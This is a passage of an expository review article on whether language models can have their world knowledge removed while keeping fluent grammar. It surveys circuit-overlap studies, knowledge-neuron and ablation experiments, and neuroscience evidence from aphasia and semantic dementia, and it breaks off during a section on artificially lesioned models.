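# Can knowledge be removed from a language model while keeping fluent language?

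## The question and what would count as success

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. After "The keys to the cabinet", a competent model gives "are" a higher probability than "is". This requires the English rule that a verb agrees with its subject even when another noun is closer. After "France, whose capital,", the same model gives "Paris" a higher probability than "Rome". This requires a fact about France, because both words are equally grammatical there. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, tested five models, including Meta's Llama-3 8B, on both kinds of prompt, and all five did well on both.

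A language model learns to write fluent English and to recall facts from the same text and training, and both abilities depend on the same large set of numbers. The question is whether the facts can be removed while the fluency stays. A model that had lost its facts but kept its grammar would still write clear English about any document it was given, but without a document it could say little about a subject such as France.

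There are practical reasons to want a fluent model with little factual knowledge. Language models make up facts, and *Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models* (Mahowald, Blank and colleagues, 2024) attributes this to training that aims at plausible continuations without checking whether they are true. A model with few facts of its own might stick more closely to the documents it is given. Facts also go out of date. When the US president changes, for example, correcting a model means finding and changing the name, updating whatever follows from it, and leaving everything else alone. Models can also repeat private details, copyrighted passages and dangerous instructions from their training text. And if facts take up much of a model, one without them could be smaller and cheaper to run.

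These aims differ in what they require. Someone whose home address a model can recite wants one fact permanently removed. A company worried about invented facts may be satisfied if the model doesn't answer. Making a model smaller requires removing a great many facts, and the most ambitious proposal is for a general model with no world knowledge.

### How a model arrives at the next word

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During training, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. If it gave probability p to the token that did come next, the penalty is −log p, which is 0 when p is 1 and grows as p approaches 0. The training program then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, to reduce the penalty. This procedure is the same whether the next token is "are" or "Paris".

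Almost all current language models are transformers, which process text in a stack of layers. Inside the stack, the model represents each token as a list of numbers, often several thousand of them, called the token's hidden state or activation. Each layer has two kinds of component, attention and the MLP (or feed-forward) component. Attention moves information between tokens, so the verb in "The keys to the old, wooden kitchen cabinet are on the table" can depend on a noun seven words back. The MLP transforms each token's state separately. Both add their output to the existing state, so a hidden state is a running sum of the contributions of earlier components. The model computes its probabilities for the next token from the last state.

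A hidden state h is also a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Researchers look in this space for directions, which are vectors v of length 1 such that the component h·v varies with some concept, such as whether the subject is plural. Replacing h with h − (h·v)v removes that component and leaves the rest of the state unchanged. Such interventions, known as activation steering, act only while the model runs, whereas editing the weights changes the model itself.

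### Form and function

Most of this research uses vocabulary from Mahowald and colleagues. Formal linguistic competence is the ability to get the form of language right. It covers which strings could be words ("blick" could be English, "bnick" could not), how parts of words combine, which words fit which slots, and how words make up sentences. It also covers many small irregularities. For example, "a days" is wrong, but "a beautiful five days in New York" is fine. Functional linguistic competence is the use of language to get things done in the world, and it draws on abilities that are not specific to language. Mahowald and colleagues list formal reasoning, world knowledge, tracking situations as a story unfolds, and social reasoning.

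World knowledge includes facts (who first walked on the moon) and common sense (what a lemon tastes like). It is the only part of functional competence that the research discussed here tries to remove. A method that also destroyed arithmetic, or the ability to follow a story, would remove too much. Mahowald and colleagues judged the reasoning of models patchy at best. Newer models reason better than that, but the distinction does not depend on this judgment.

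It rests on evidence from the human brain. A network of areas in the frontal and temporal lobes, usually on the left, responds when people hear, read or produce sentences, but responds little, if at all, when they do sums, listen to music or read computer code. In the newest study, *Evidence from formal logical reasoning reveals that the language of thought*, Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026) scanned volunteers' brains while they worked out the rule that turns one list of numbers into another, or judged whether a conclusion followed from its premises. The language areas showed little or no response to the logical demands of these tasks. Two people with severe aphasia, a loss of language after brain damage, did no better than chance at understanding sentences but scored 25 and 26 out of 30 on a standard test of reasoning with visual patterns.

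The closest experiment on world knowledge is in *The Language Network Is Recruited but Not Required for Nonverbal Event Semantics* (Ivanova, Mineroff and colleagues, 2021). Two men with global aphasia, which affects both speaking and understanding, judged whether line drawings showed plausible events (a cop arresting a criminal) or implausible ones (the criminal arresting the cop). They were right 91.0% and 84.6% of the time, compared with 95.7% for healthy people of their age. When they had to decide whether a sentence matched the same drawings, they scored 60.8% and 46.4%, where guessing gives 50% and the healthy group scored 98.3%. However, the language network was also active in healthy volunteers during the picture task, even though the task didn't require it. Similarly, a component of a model that becomes active when a fact comes up may not be needed to recall that fact.

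A language model that kept fluent language but lost knowledge would be the reverse of aphasia, which leaves knowledge without language. Its nearest human counterpart is semantic dementia, a disease of the temporal lobes that slowly erodes concepts. Patients' speech is fluent but empty, and according to *An update on semantic dementia*, they can repeat "violin" or "caterpillar" with no idea what the word means. *Semantic dementia Brazilian study of nineteen cases* (Senaha, Caramelli and colleagues, 2007) found fluent speech and intact syntax in all nineteen patients, who could name on average only 10.4 of 60 pictures. They understood sentences (89.2% correct) better than single words (72.4%). They also did badly on nonverbal tests of concepts, so the loss was not limited to vocabulary.

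This is only partly encouraging, because the patient with the lowest score for sentences kept stopping to ask what words such as "pushes" and "pulls" meant, and some word forms deteriorate along with the concepts. Rogers, Graham and Patterson (2015), in *Semantic impairment disrupts perception, memory, and naming of secondary but not primary*, describe patients who produce "blinked" without trouble but turn "drink" into "drinked". On their account, a regular form follows the general pattern, while an exception needs support from the meaning of the particular word. *Origins of Dissociations in the English Past Tense* reports that some patients lose concepts but keep their irregular verbs, and others do the opposite, so the link is not absolute. Still, irregular forms are a sensible first place to check whether removing facts from a model has damaged its grammar.

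None of this shows that a transformer separates functions the way a brain does. In *From Language to Cognition*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues compared models at 34 points during training with recordings from the human language network. They found that the resemblance tracked the growth of formal competence more closely than that of functional competence. This suggests that models develop something comparable to the network, but it leaves open where they store facts. Hanna and colleagues approached that question by studying circuits, the small parts of a model that are sufficient for one task.

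### Whether the line is too sharp

The human evidence is contested. *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment due to aphasia* reports poor reasoning in people with the deepest language loss, those who cannot produce meaningful language or match a word to a picture. Patients who had mainly lost grammar did relatively well, and on this view the famous case studies describe these milder cases. The objection has some force, because the two men studied by Ivanova and colleagues matched spoken words to pictures correctly 60 and 61 times out of 66. They had lost the grammar of English but kept a fair amount of its word meanings, so their good judgement of pictures cannot show that knowledge survives the loss of both.

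Leivada, Dentella and Murphy (2023), in *The Quo Vadis of the Relationship between Language and Large Language Models*, call a sharp line between formal competence and the rest of cognition untenable. They point out that even the frequency of a word may reflect how people perceive the world, and that damage to an adult brain cannot show that language and thought developed separately. Van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models*, find the distinction useful but hard to apply. An aphasic patient can show abilities without using language, such as composing music or sorting pictures, but a text model can be tested only in words. Its wrong answers may therefore come from a failure of formal competence or of other cognitive abilities.

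The line between formal and functional competence is hardest to draw for meaning. Mahowald and colleagues count the meanings of words and their combinations as formal, and general conceptual knowledge as functional. Three of them have since conceded, in *What does it mean to understand language?* (Casto, Fedorenko and colleagues, 2025), that the exact boundary is "somewhat elusive". For example, Hanna and colleagues class "Roses are a type of [flower]" as formal, because it tests word meaning, and "France, whose capital, [Paris]" as functional. Yet someone who did not know that roses are flowers would be missing a fact about roses.

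We can test whether a method separates form from fact without first deciding how to classify borderline cases such as knowledge about roses, because some cases are clear: subject-verb agreement is form, and the capital of France is fact. But since the boundary is blurred, we should expect a method that removes a great deal of knowledge to remove some word meanings too.

### Refusal, suppression and removal

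A model that no longer answers "Paris" when asked for the capital of France may simply be refusing, for example by replying that it cannot discuss geography. In that case the model still has the fact, and a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower stands in the centre of" may well bring it out.

Suppression is a deeper change that leaves the model unable to state the fact, though its weights still contain it. For example, if an engineer subtracts a direction from the hidden states whenever France comes up, the model might name Lyon as the capital. When the engineer stops subtracting it, the model answers "Paris" again.

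A fact has been removed when the model's weights no longer contain it. The clearest example is a model whose training text never gave the capital of France. It can answer "Paris" only by luck or by inferring it from something else.

Edited weights are harder to classify, because an edit may erase a fact or only block the usual way the model retrieves it. Researchers can test this by trying to recover the fact, whether by rewording the question, asking in another language, looking for the answer in the hidden states, or briefly training the model on other material. If any of these recovers the fact, the edit only suppressed it. If none does, removal is more likely, but a better attempt might still succeed.

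### Tests of success

A successful method must lower closed-book accuracy, the share of factual questions the model answers correctly with no helpful text, while keeping several other scores high. On multiple-choice questions with four options, accuracy should fall to about 25% under several phrasings, since rewording a question can change a model's answer. Low accuracy is not enough on its own, because a model that produces gibberish would also pass this test.

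The model should therefore remain as accurate on open-book questions, which are the same sort of question accompanied by a passage that contains the answer. Ideally, the passage describes an imaginary country, so that the model can't answer from knowledge stored in its weights. If open-book accuracy falls, the method has damaged the model's ability to read or made it refuse the whole topic.

Grammar needs a separate test, usually one made of minimal pairs. Each pair has two sentences that differ in one grammatical point, such as "The truck has clearly tipped over" and "The truck has ever tipped over". The model passes if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability. BLiMP, the standard collection, covers 67 grammatical phenomena. Guessing scores 50%, and people score about 89%. Using invented words almost entirely prevents factual knowledge from affecting the result. For example,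 Hanna and colleagues tested whether a model that had read about one "trult" would use the plural "trults" for two.

Picking the better of two finished sentences is easier than composing one, so the model must also write fluently on its own. The judge should grade only the form of that writing, not its truth, so "The capital of France is Lyon" should count as a good sentence.

Training records suggest that these tests of form measure something other than knowledge. In *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations emerges* (2026), automatic ratings of a model's own writing jumped between 5 and 13 billion tokens of training, while scores for knowledge and reasoning showed no matching jump. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that OLMo 2, an open model, passed 80% on BLiMP within 25 billion tokens but needed at least 300 billion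 to rise steadily above chance on stories about characters with false beliefs. A model can evidently write well before it can do much else. It may not be able to return to that state after learning the facts, however, because later learning may have reused the same weights.

Many studies report perplexity instead, since it takes little computation. Perplexity is the exponential of the average penalty −log p over a text, and lower is better. Its weakness is that it combines errors of every kind. Suppose a ten-token sentence ends in "Paris", and a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.9 and each of the other nine tokens 0.5. Its perplexity is about 1.9. If a removal method lowers the probability of "Paris" to 0.001 and changes nothing else, perplexity roughly doubles to 3.7, although the model's grammar is as good as before. Perplexity would also rise to 3.7 if the model still gave "Paris"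 0.9 but became 900 times less likely to use the right verb.

Perplexity can also fail to detect damage. Few tokens in ordinary text depend on any given fact or rare construction, so a method could remove either and barely change the average. There is also no good evidence that perplexity tracks form more closely than function. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) compared six sizes of Pythia, a family of open models, and found that better prediction of text tended to go with better functional scores (a correlation of −0.68, which could be chance with only six models). A very large rise in perplexity does show that something has broken. Identifying what broke requires deciding which tokens depend on facts, then computing perplexity separately for those tokens and for the rest.

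## Circuits for grammar and circuits for facts in five models

If a model used one set of parts for grammar and another for facts, an engineer could disable the parts for facts and leave the others alone. Hanna and colleagues looked for this division in five open models: Llama-3 8B, Qwen-2 7B, Mistral 7B, OLMo 7B and Gemma-2 2B. The models have between 2 and 8 billion parameters, about the most the method could handle, and were trained only to predict text. The study used ten main tasks, five formal and five functional, with 500 examples of each. In every example, the model's next word shows whether it has the ability being tested.

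| Group | Ability | Example prompt | Next word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal | Subject-verb agreement | The keys on the cabinet | are |
| Formal | Gender of pronouns | The heroine went home because | she |
| Formal | "Ever" and "never" | The customer that the managers liked has | never |
| Formal | Categories of things | Roses are a type of | flower |
| Formal | Plurals of invented words | First, there was one trult. Now there are two | trults |
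| Functional | Working out who receives something | Mary and John went to the shop. John gave a drink to | Mary |
| Functional | Tracking objects in boxes | The key is in Box F, the book is in Box Q. Box Q contains the | book |
| Functional | Tracking colours | I see a red cup and a blue pen. What colour is the pen? | blue |
| Functional | Comparing years | The war lasted from the year 1842 to the year 18 | 43 to 99 |
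| Functional | World knowledge | France, whose capital, | Paris |

The researchers also ran the capitals task in reverse, from city to country. All five models scored at least 86% on every formal task and at least 93% on capitals. Scores were lower on some of the other functional tasks, ranging from 55% to 79% on identifying who receives something, and OLMo scored only 42% on the boxes task.

### How to find a circuit

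The method treats a model as a network whose components are the MLP layers and the attention heads, several of which run in parallel in each attention layer. Each component adds its output to a running sum that all later components take as input, so each component is connected to every later one. A circuit is a small set of these connections that is enough to perform one task.

The search begins with pairs of prompts, one clean and one corrupted, that differ slightly and call for different answers. For example, the clean prompt "First, there was one trult. Now there are two" is paired with "First, there were two trults. Now there is one". The researchers then score how strongly the model prefers the right word. In this example, the score is the logit of "trults" minus the logit of "trult". A logit is the raw number a model gives a word before converting these numbers to probabilities.

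Next they ask how much each connection matters to that score. The direct way is to run the clean prompt, replace what passes along one connection with what would have passed along it on the corrupted prompt, and see how far the score changes. But this takes a separate run for every connection, so they estimate the change instead:

estimated effect = (z′ − z) · g

Here z and z′ are the sending component's outputs on the clean and corrupted prompts, and g is the gradient, the rate at which the score changes as the receiving component's input changes. If corruption raises the output by 0.2 in one dimension, and the score falls by 3 for each unit of increase there, that dimension contributes −0.6. Two forward runs and one backward pass give estimates for all the connections. Because the gradient at a single point can be misleading, the researchers average it over several points between the two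 prompts.

They then rank the connections by the size of the estimated effect, ignoring its sign, and keep the top n. To test this set, they run the clean prompt again but fill all the other connections with values from the corrupted prompt. (Hanna and colleagues criticise earlier work on language-selective units for setting units to zero, which can derail a model whatever those units do.) The result is a faithfulness score:

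F = (m_C − m_0) / (m − m_0)

In this formula, m is the intact model's score on the clean prompt, m_0 is its score on the corrupted prompt, and m_C is the score with only the circuit left clean. In the study's "trults" example, m is 3.51, m_0 is −2.41 and m_C is 3.29. F is therefore 5.70/5.92, or about 0.96, so the circuit recovers about 96% of the difference in score between the two prompts. For each task, the researchers looked for the smallest n that gives an F of at least 0.85.

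The resulting circuits are small, containing on average 0.40% of a model's connections for pronouns, 0.71% for agreement, 0.99% for capitals and 4.75% for categories. These figures don't show that grammar needs less than 1% of the model, because during the test the remaining connections still carry the results of processing a nearly identical sentence, including whatever leads the model to predict a verb. The agreement circuit only changes the choice from "is" to "are" and could not write English on its own. Similarly, the capitals circuit has to distinguish Paris from Rome, but it need not include whatever leads the model to predict a city.

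### How much the circuits overlap

The first way to compare two circuits is intersection over union (IoU), the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. If two circuits of 100 connections share 20, their IoU is 20/180, or 0.11.

Hanna and colleagues found that the five formal circuits overlapped only slightly more with each other than with the functional circuits. The median IoU was 0.15 between two formal tasks, 0.11 between two functional tasks, and 0.11 between a formal and a functional task. If a model had a single grammar module, similar to the language network in the brain, the formal circuits would share most of their connections with each other and few with the functional circuits. When the researchers grouped tasks by their patterns of overlap, comparing years fell in the same group as agreement, "never" and invented plurals, while categories fell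 in the group with the tasks about people, boxes and colours.

An IoU of 0.11 is a larger overlap than it seems. Random circuits built to resemble real ones mostly had an IoU below 0.02 with them, and even the two directions of the capitals task, nearly the same task, reached only 0.43. In Llama-3, three versions of the year comparison, one of them about prices, overlapped by 0.25 to 0.31. Differences in size also lower the IoU. If the pronoun circuit lay entirely inside the category circuit, their IoU would still be only about 0.08, because the category circuit is twelve times as large. The researchers therefore also measured what share of one circuit another contains. Most other circuits contained much of the small agreement and pronoun circuits, but this mainly reflected size and did not separate the two groups cleanly either.

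The method is also noisy. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, repeatedly resampled the examples for a task and searched for its circuit again, using three models of up to a billion parameters. Circuits for the same task in the same model overlapped by only 0.56 on average. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports that different sentence templates for a single task activate distinct circuits, so there may be no single agreement circuit. This noise could hide a modest difference between the groups, but it is less likely to hide a unified grammar module, because 0.15 is far below 0.56.

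The overlap between groups might also arise because the functional prompts are written in English, so their circuits include some grammar. To check this, Hanna and colleagues rewrote the functional tasks for Llama-3 without sentences. For example, the year comparison became "1842 < 18", and the capitals task became an analogy between country names and cities. Overlap with the formal tasks was about as low as before, but still above zero.

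The parts that the circuits share are mostly MLP layers. Every circuit includes all of the model's MLP layers, and 69% of the connections common to all tasks link one MLP to another, from the bottom of the model to the top. Hanna and colleagues call this the "MLP backbone". It makes up at least half of each circuit, although leaving it out lowers the median IoU only from 0.11 to 0.10.

The backbone matters for removing knowledge because many researchers think MLP layers store facts. Disabling whole layers to remove facts would probably damage every other task too. But the backbone doesn't show that facts and grammar are stored in the same neurons. An MLP layer contains thousands of internal neurons, and the method treats the layer as one component, so two tasks could use different neurons in the same layer. The study's finer analysis didn't look inside the MLPs either, because its "neurons"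 were the individual dimensions of each component's output.

### Running one task's circuit on another task

The second comparison measures how well the circuit for one task performs another. The researchers run the connections found for the first task on the prompts of the second and calculate F for the second task. They call this cross-task faithfulness.

| Comparison | Median IoU | Median cross-task faithfulness |
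|---|---|---|
| Two formal tasks | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Two functional tasks | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| One formal, one functional | 0.11 | 0.01 in one direction, 0.05 in the other |

Here the two groups do separate, though all the scores are low. A circuit for one grammar task typically recovers only about a ninth of the model's performance on another, but that is still more than it recovers on a functional task. The pattern across all the tasks is more persuasive than the medians. When Hanna and colleagues grouped tasks by which circuits performed them best, all five formal tasks fell into one cluster. The year, people, box and colour tasks formed another, and the two capitals tasks formed a third. The formal cluster appeared again when they required circuits to reach 90% instead of 85%. It was clearer when they built circuits from whole components or from output dimensions, although those circuits took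 up 12% to 40% of the model.

*Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano, 2026), a follow-up study with the same method, found a similar split between grammar and arithmetic. It defined each task's circuit as the most important 2.5% of connections, and tested five models, including newer ones. In Llama-3.1 8B, the pronoun circuit recovered 0.94 of the performance on agreement, while the circuit for sums recovered 0.25. In Qwen3 8B, the split was weaker. The same two circuits recovered 0.22 and −0.01, and the category circuit recovered 0.07. A circuit for one grammar task can therefore recover performance on another, but how much it recovers depends heavily on the model and the pair of tasks.

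The two measures can disagree because IoU counts all connections equally, though some matter more than others. The two circuits above share 20 of their 100 connections, which gives an IoU of only 0.11. If those 20 carry most of the effect on both tasks, each circuit will still do well on the other's task. A circuit can also overlap heavily with another and perform poorly. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024), an earlier study by the same three researchers, built a circuit for working out who receives something that contained at least 90% of the components in a circuit found by hand, but its faithfulness was 0%. For the year comparison, a circuit that met the same condition reached 51%.

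Hanna and colleagues suggest that models contain a loose pool of mechanisms for grammar, and that different combinations of them can be sufficient for the same task. A circuit search finds one sufficient combination, so it may find different connections for two grammar tasks even though each circuit can partly perform the other task. This would explain both the low overlap and the better transfer among grammar tasks, but the study did not test this interpretation separately.

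If it is right, grammar may survive damage to one route because others remain. But facts may also have spare routes, so that blocking one would suppress the fact without removing it. Earlier circuit research has found that when part of a circuit is switched off, components that seemed unimportant sometimes compensate.

### Which tasks bear on world knowledge

Among the functional tasks, only the capitals task clearly requires recalling a fact from the weights, so the evidence about world knowledge comes from one kind of fact, tested in two directions. The tasks about people, boxes and colours test reading, because the answer is in the prompt, and comparing years is a form of reasoning. A model without world knowledge should keep all four of these abilities, so the division between formal and functional tasks is not quite the one that matters here. Encouragingly, the capitals tasks formed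 a cluster apart from both grammar and the other functional tasks. But capitals are among the most frequently repeated facts in any training text, and the study does not show that birth dates or the side effects of a drug would behave the same way.

The evidence is less encouraging if the category task, a borderline case, also counts as a test of knowledge. It grouped with the functional tasks when the researchers compared the circuits' connections, but with the grammar tasks when they compared what the circuits could do. Hanna and colleagues are inclined to think the second measure is the better guide. If so, knowledge of what kinds of things there are may be hard to separate from the ability to use words.

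The format of a task may also affect which other tasks share its circuit. Kisako and colleagues included a grammar exercise in which the model had to name the head word of a phrase in a short sentence. In Qwen3 8B, the circuit for this exercise recovered none of the performance on agreement (−0.03) but 0.47 of the performance on writing out a sum such as "2 * 1 + 3" in words, possibly because both exercises require the model to work on material quoted in the prompt. Task format could also explain some of the separation between formal and functional tasks in the main study, because three of the functional tasks require the model to find a word in the prompt and none of the formal tasks do.

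All ten tasks also end after a single choice, so they do not test fluent writing. Fluent writing involves many choices that no minimal contrast between two prompts would isolate, such as when to end a sentence or which preposition follows a verb.

Finally, cross-task faithfulness measures what a circuit can do on its own, but removing knowledge while keeping fluent language depends on what the rest of the model can do without that circuit. The capitals circuit may be unable to choose between "is" and "are" by itself and still contain connections the model needs for agreement. Testing this would require disabling the capitals circuit and then checking the model's grammar, which Hanna and colleagues did not do.

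## Switching off neurons and weights to see what fails

Neurologists learned much of what they know about language in the brain by seeing which abilities patients lose after damage to a particular area. Researchers can deliberately damage a language model by setting some of its neurons or weights to zero, or overwriting them, and then test it again. They call this ablation or lesioning. It measures what the rest of the model can do when a part is missing, which Hanna and colleagues did not measure.

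### Knowledge neurons

In 2022 Damai Dai and colleagues studied BERT, an early Google model that fills in missing words. They called small groups of neurons that seemed to hold a single fact "knowledge neurons". These neurons are in the MLP layers, and their values determine what each layer adds to the hidden state. They argued that a fact such as "Canada's capital is Ottawa" depends on two to five of these neurons, usually in the top layers. When they set those neurons to zero, the right answer became less likely, and the probabilities of other words changed little.

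The method gives every neuron a score on each prompt:

score = a · ∫₀¹ P′(γa) dγ

Here a is the neuron's normal value, and P′ is the rate at which the probability P of the right answer changes with that value. In practice, a program raises the neuron from 0 to a in small steps and averages the rate. The expression equals P(a) − P(0), which is how much the probability of the right answer would drop if this neuron alone were set to zero. The program then keeps the neurons that score at least 20% of the maximum on at least 70% of the prompts for the same fact. If necessary, it adjusts the 70% threshold in steps of 5 percentage points until two to five neurons remain.

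This makes two of the original findings less impressive. The procedure stops only when it has a handful of neurons, however widely the fact is spread across the model. It also picks those neurons because zeroing them lowers the probability of the answer. It remains to be shown that the neurons have anything to do with facts in particular.

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) checked this in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?* by running the same method on grammar. They used 1,000 pairs of sentences such as "Carl cures those horses" and "Carl cures that horses", where "this", "that", "these" or "those" must agree with a noun. The method found two neurons in BERT. One, the plural neuron, came up for every combination of "these" or "those" with a noun. The other came up for 93% of combinations with "this" and 75% with "that". Zeroing the plural neuron made plural words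 less likely and most singular words more likely. This held even for words not used in the search, such as "several" and "both".

By the method's measures, the agreement neurons are as localised as the fact neurons. To end up with two to five neurons, Niu and colleagues had to set the threshold between 62% and 78% of prompts for six tests of agreement, and between 52% and 81% for six kinds of fact. Both groups of neurons lie in BERT's top layers and have limited effect on what the model does. Zeroing the agreement neurons reversed at most 5.2% of BERT's choices. In two larger models, attempts to change facts this way succeeded between 1.66% and 47.86% of the time.

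Switching off a few neurons can make "Ottawa" less likely. If that means they store Canada's capital, then by the same reasoning the plural neuron stores a rule of English. Niu and colleagues reject both conclusions and think that MLP neurons instead hold patterns about which words tend to go together. For example, zeroing the plural neuron also lowered the probability of "scattered", which is not a plural word ("scattered rioting" is good English) but usually comes before plural nouns.

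They also suggest that facts and grammar may share a single mechanism, but their evidence doesn't establish this, because the two could still use different neurons in the same layers. The results do mean that finding "knowledge neurons" doesn't prove that a fact has been found, and that BERT's top layers are not a store of facts that an engineer could delete without affecting grammar.

Niu and colleagues found similar problems with a stronger technique, rank-one model editing (ROME), which rewrites weights in an MLP layer so that the model gives a new answer. After an edit that made Rome the capital of Canada, GPT-2 XL still completed "Ottawa is the capital" with "of Canada's federalist system of government". After another edit, it recommended a lawyer for a toothache but still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain". An edit that changed the model's verb from "are" to "is" after "the authors"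 did not change its verb after "the pilots". The edits worked on at least 96% of the prompts they targeted, but they left other ways of expressing the same fact intact.

Ablating more neurons has larger effects. In *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs*, Saki Norouzi, Masjedi and Hitzler (2025) used a similar score to find the neurons in Llama-3 8B that matter most for predicting a noun, verb, adjective or adverb. They cut each test sentence at a point where ten machine-written continuations all began with the same part of speech as the original. Disabling 1.1% of the neurons, or about 5,000, changed the part of speech of the next word 41.2% of the time, compared with 3.6% for random neurons. So grammar depends on particular neurons, although they are spread over all 32 layers. The experiment measured only parts of speech, so it doesn't show whether facts depend on the same neurons.

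### Units that respond to sentences

Neuroscientists locate the language network in a person's brain by comparing its response to sentences with its response to lists of non-words. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, applied this "localiser" to 18 models. Their units are the individual numbers in the hidden states that each layer passes on. For every unit, the method records how large the activation is, ignoring its sign, on each sentence and each list. It then computes

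t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

where m₁ and m₂ are the average sizes for sentences and lists, s₁² and s₂² are the variances, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of items. The units with the highest t count as language units. Zeroing them caused severe failures on language tasks, whereas zeroing the same number of random units did not. The selected units also predicted activity in the human language network better than random ones did.

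Hanna and colleagues offer another explanation. A few units in large models have activations up to 20 times larger than the rest, and even storing their values imprecisely can ruin a model's output. A method that selects units by differences in activation is likely to pick these outliers. Zeroing them would harm every ability, including language, so the failures on language tasks would not be evidence of a language network.

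The formula for t partly protects against this. Multiplying all of a unit's activations by 20 also multiplies their spread by 20, so t stays the same, and a unit does not rank at the top just because its activations are large. But an outlier that reliably responds differently to sentences and non-words will still be on the list.

The localiser has been unreliable for other abilities. When AlKhamissi and colleagues used it to look for units that support demanding mental work or reasoning about other people's minds, ablating those units affected the relevant tests in some models but not in others. Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues repeated this in 11 language models and five models that also process images (*Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, 2025). They looked for units by comparing hard sums with easy ones, and stories about false beliefs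 with stories about outdated photographs. Ablating the top 1% of units did not reliably do more harm than ablating random ones. On one mathematics test, ablating the bottom 1%, the least active units, did significantly more harm than ablating the top 1%. Ablating the units chosen for arithmetic also harmed performance on the belief tests more than ablating the units chosen for beliefs.

How strongly a neuron fires may be a poor guide to how much it matters. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) ranked neurons that favour Chinese or English by how strongly they fire and by their estimated effect on the model's predictions, and the two rankings gave different results.

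Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) come closest to answering the concern about outliers, in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*. They used the same formula to compare the grammatical and ungrammatical sentences in BLiMP. When they ran the search separately on two halves of the sentences for one phenomenon, 63% to 95% of the selected units were the same. As a control, they took only grammatical sentences and randomly labelled half of them "ungrammatical". The overlap was then 1.03%, but it would have remained high if outliers came top whatever the comparison.

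When Kryvosheieva and colleagues ablated the top 1% of units for a grammatical phenomenon, accuracy on it fell by 7.61% on average, compared with 1.68% for random units. Ablating the grammar units also did more harm than ablating random ones when activations were replaced with their average values instead of zero, so the damage does not come only from setting activations to zero. The effect varied widely between models, with accuracy falling by 20.91% in Gemma-3 4B but only 0.76% in a DeepSeek model. The study measured only grammar, so it does not show whether the same ablations would also have harmed other abilities.

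The original localiser would be unsuitable for separating facts from grammar even if the outlier objection were fully answered. A list of non-words lacks grammar, meaning and information about the world, so units that respond more to sentences could be responding to any of the three.

### Units for agreement, neurons for reasoning

In the seven models that Kryvosheieva and colleagues tested, which have 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters, most grammatical phenomena relied largely on their own units rather than on a general grammar module. The main exception was agreement. Three types of agreement, between subject and verb, between determiner and noun ("these horses") and between a pronoun and the person it refers to ("Katherine" and "herself"), shared 15% to 23% of their units with one another, but only 6% to 8% with other kinds of grammar. Agreement in Russian and Chinese showed a broadly similar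 pattern in the one model tested.

Kryvosheieva and colleagues tested whether these units are specific to grammar by making a second set of altered sentences. They swapped nouns or verbs for others of similar length and frequency, which spoils the meaning but not the grammar. The units that responded to these changes overlapped with the agreement units by 13.33%. They note that this is somewhat less than the overlap between different kinds of agreement. But it is more than the overlap between agreement and the rest of grammar, so the agreement units seem at least partly involved in meaning. The study did not test factual recall, so it doesn't show how removing these units would affect it.

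The best evidence for separate parts comes from larger models. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) tested six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks: eight on language, 20 on formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and computer code), nine on physical reasoning and nine on social reasoning. They estimated the importance of individual neurons in the MLP layers, much as Hanna and colleagues did for connections. For each task they kept the most important 0.1%, or 1,311 to 2,523 neurons depending on the model. The average overlap between these sets of neurons (intersection over union) was 12.9% for two tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for two tasks in different domains.

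Han and colleagues then disabled the neurons for one task and tested the model on another.

| Domain of the disabled neurons | Drop in accuracy on other tasks in that domain | Drop in accuracy on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

In the main experiment, as in the circuit tests, the researchers replaced the chosen neurons' values with those from a slightly different prompt. If the two prompts are "86 + 15 =" and "86 + 16 =", neurons that handle grammar will have almost the same values on both, so swapping those values could hardly affect the sum. The figure of under 0.5% therefore does not show on its own that arithmetic survives the loss of grammar neurons. Han and colleagues report similar results when they set neurons to zero or to their averages,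 which is more convincing.

The split between language and everything else also appeared in GPT-2, a much weaker model that did no better than chance on the reasoning tasks and so cannot have had working mechanisms for reasoning. Some of the low overlap between language and the other tasks may therefore reflect differences in the wording and format of the prompts. The finer division among the three kinds of reasoning appeared only in the capable models, and the ablation results are harder to explain by differences between prompts.

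Like the agreement study, this one did not test factual recall separately, and none of its tasks involve recalling a fact such as the capital of France. The borderline task on categories, in which "sapphires, and other" should lead to "gems", counts as language. The physical tasks are closer to world knowledge, if that includes common sense. Predicting that a rubber duck floats and an iron chain sinks requires some knowledge of ducks and chains. But the tasks also require applying that knowledge to a described situation, so a wrong answer could just as easily come from bad reasoning as from missing knowledge.

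### Artificial aphasia

Other researchers have damaged models and diagnosed them as a clinician would a patient. The largest such survey, *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (Roll, Kries and colleagues, 2026), tested five models of about 1 billion parameters from the Llama, Gemma and OLMo families. Each lesion set to zero 25%, 50%, 75% or all of the weights in one matrix, which was one of a layer's four attention matrices or three MLP matrices. The damaged models answered 20 prompts from the Text Aphasia Battery, which cover short pieces of writing, understanding of words and sentences, and repetition. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then checked the 112,426 outputs for 21 symptoms.

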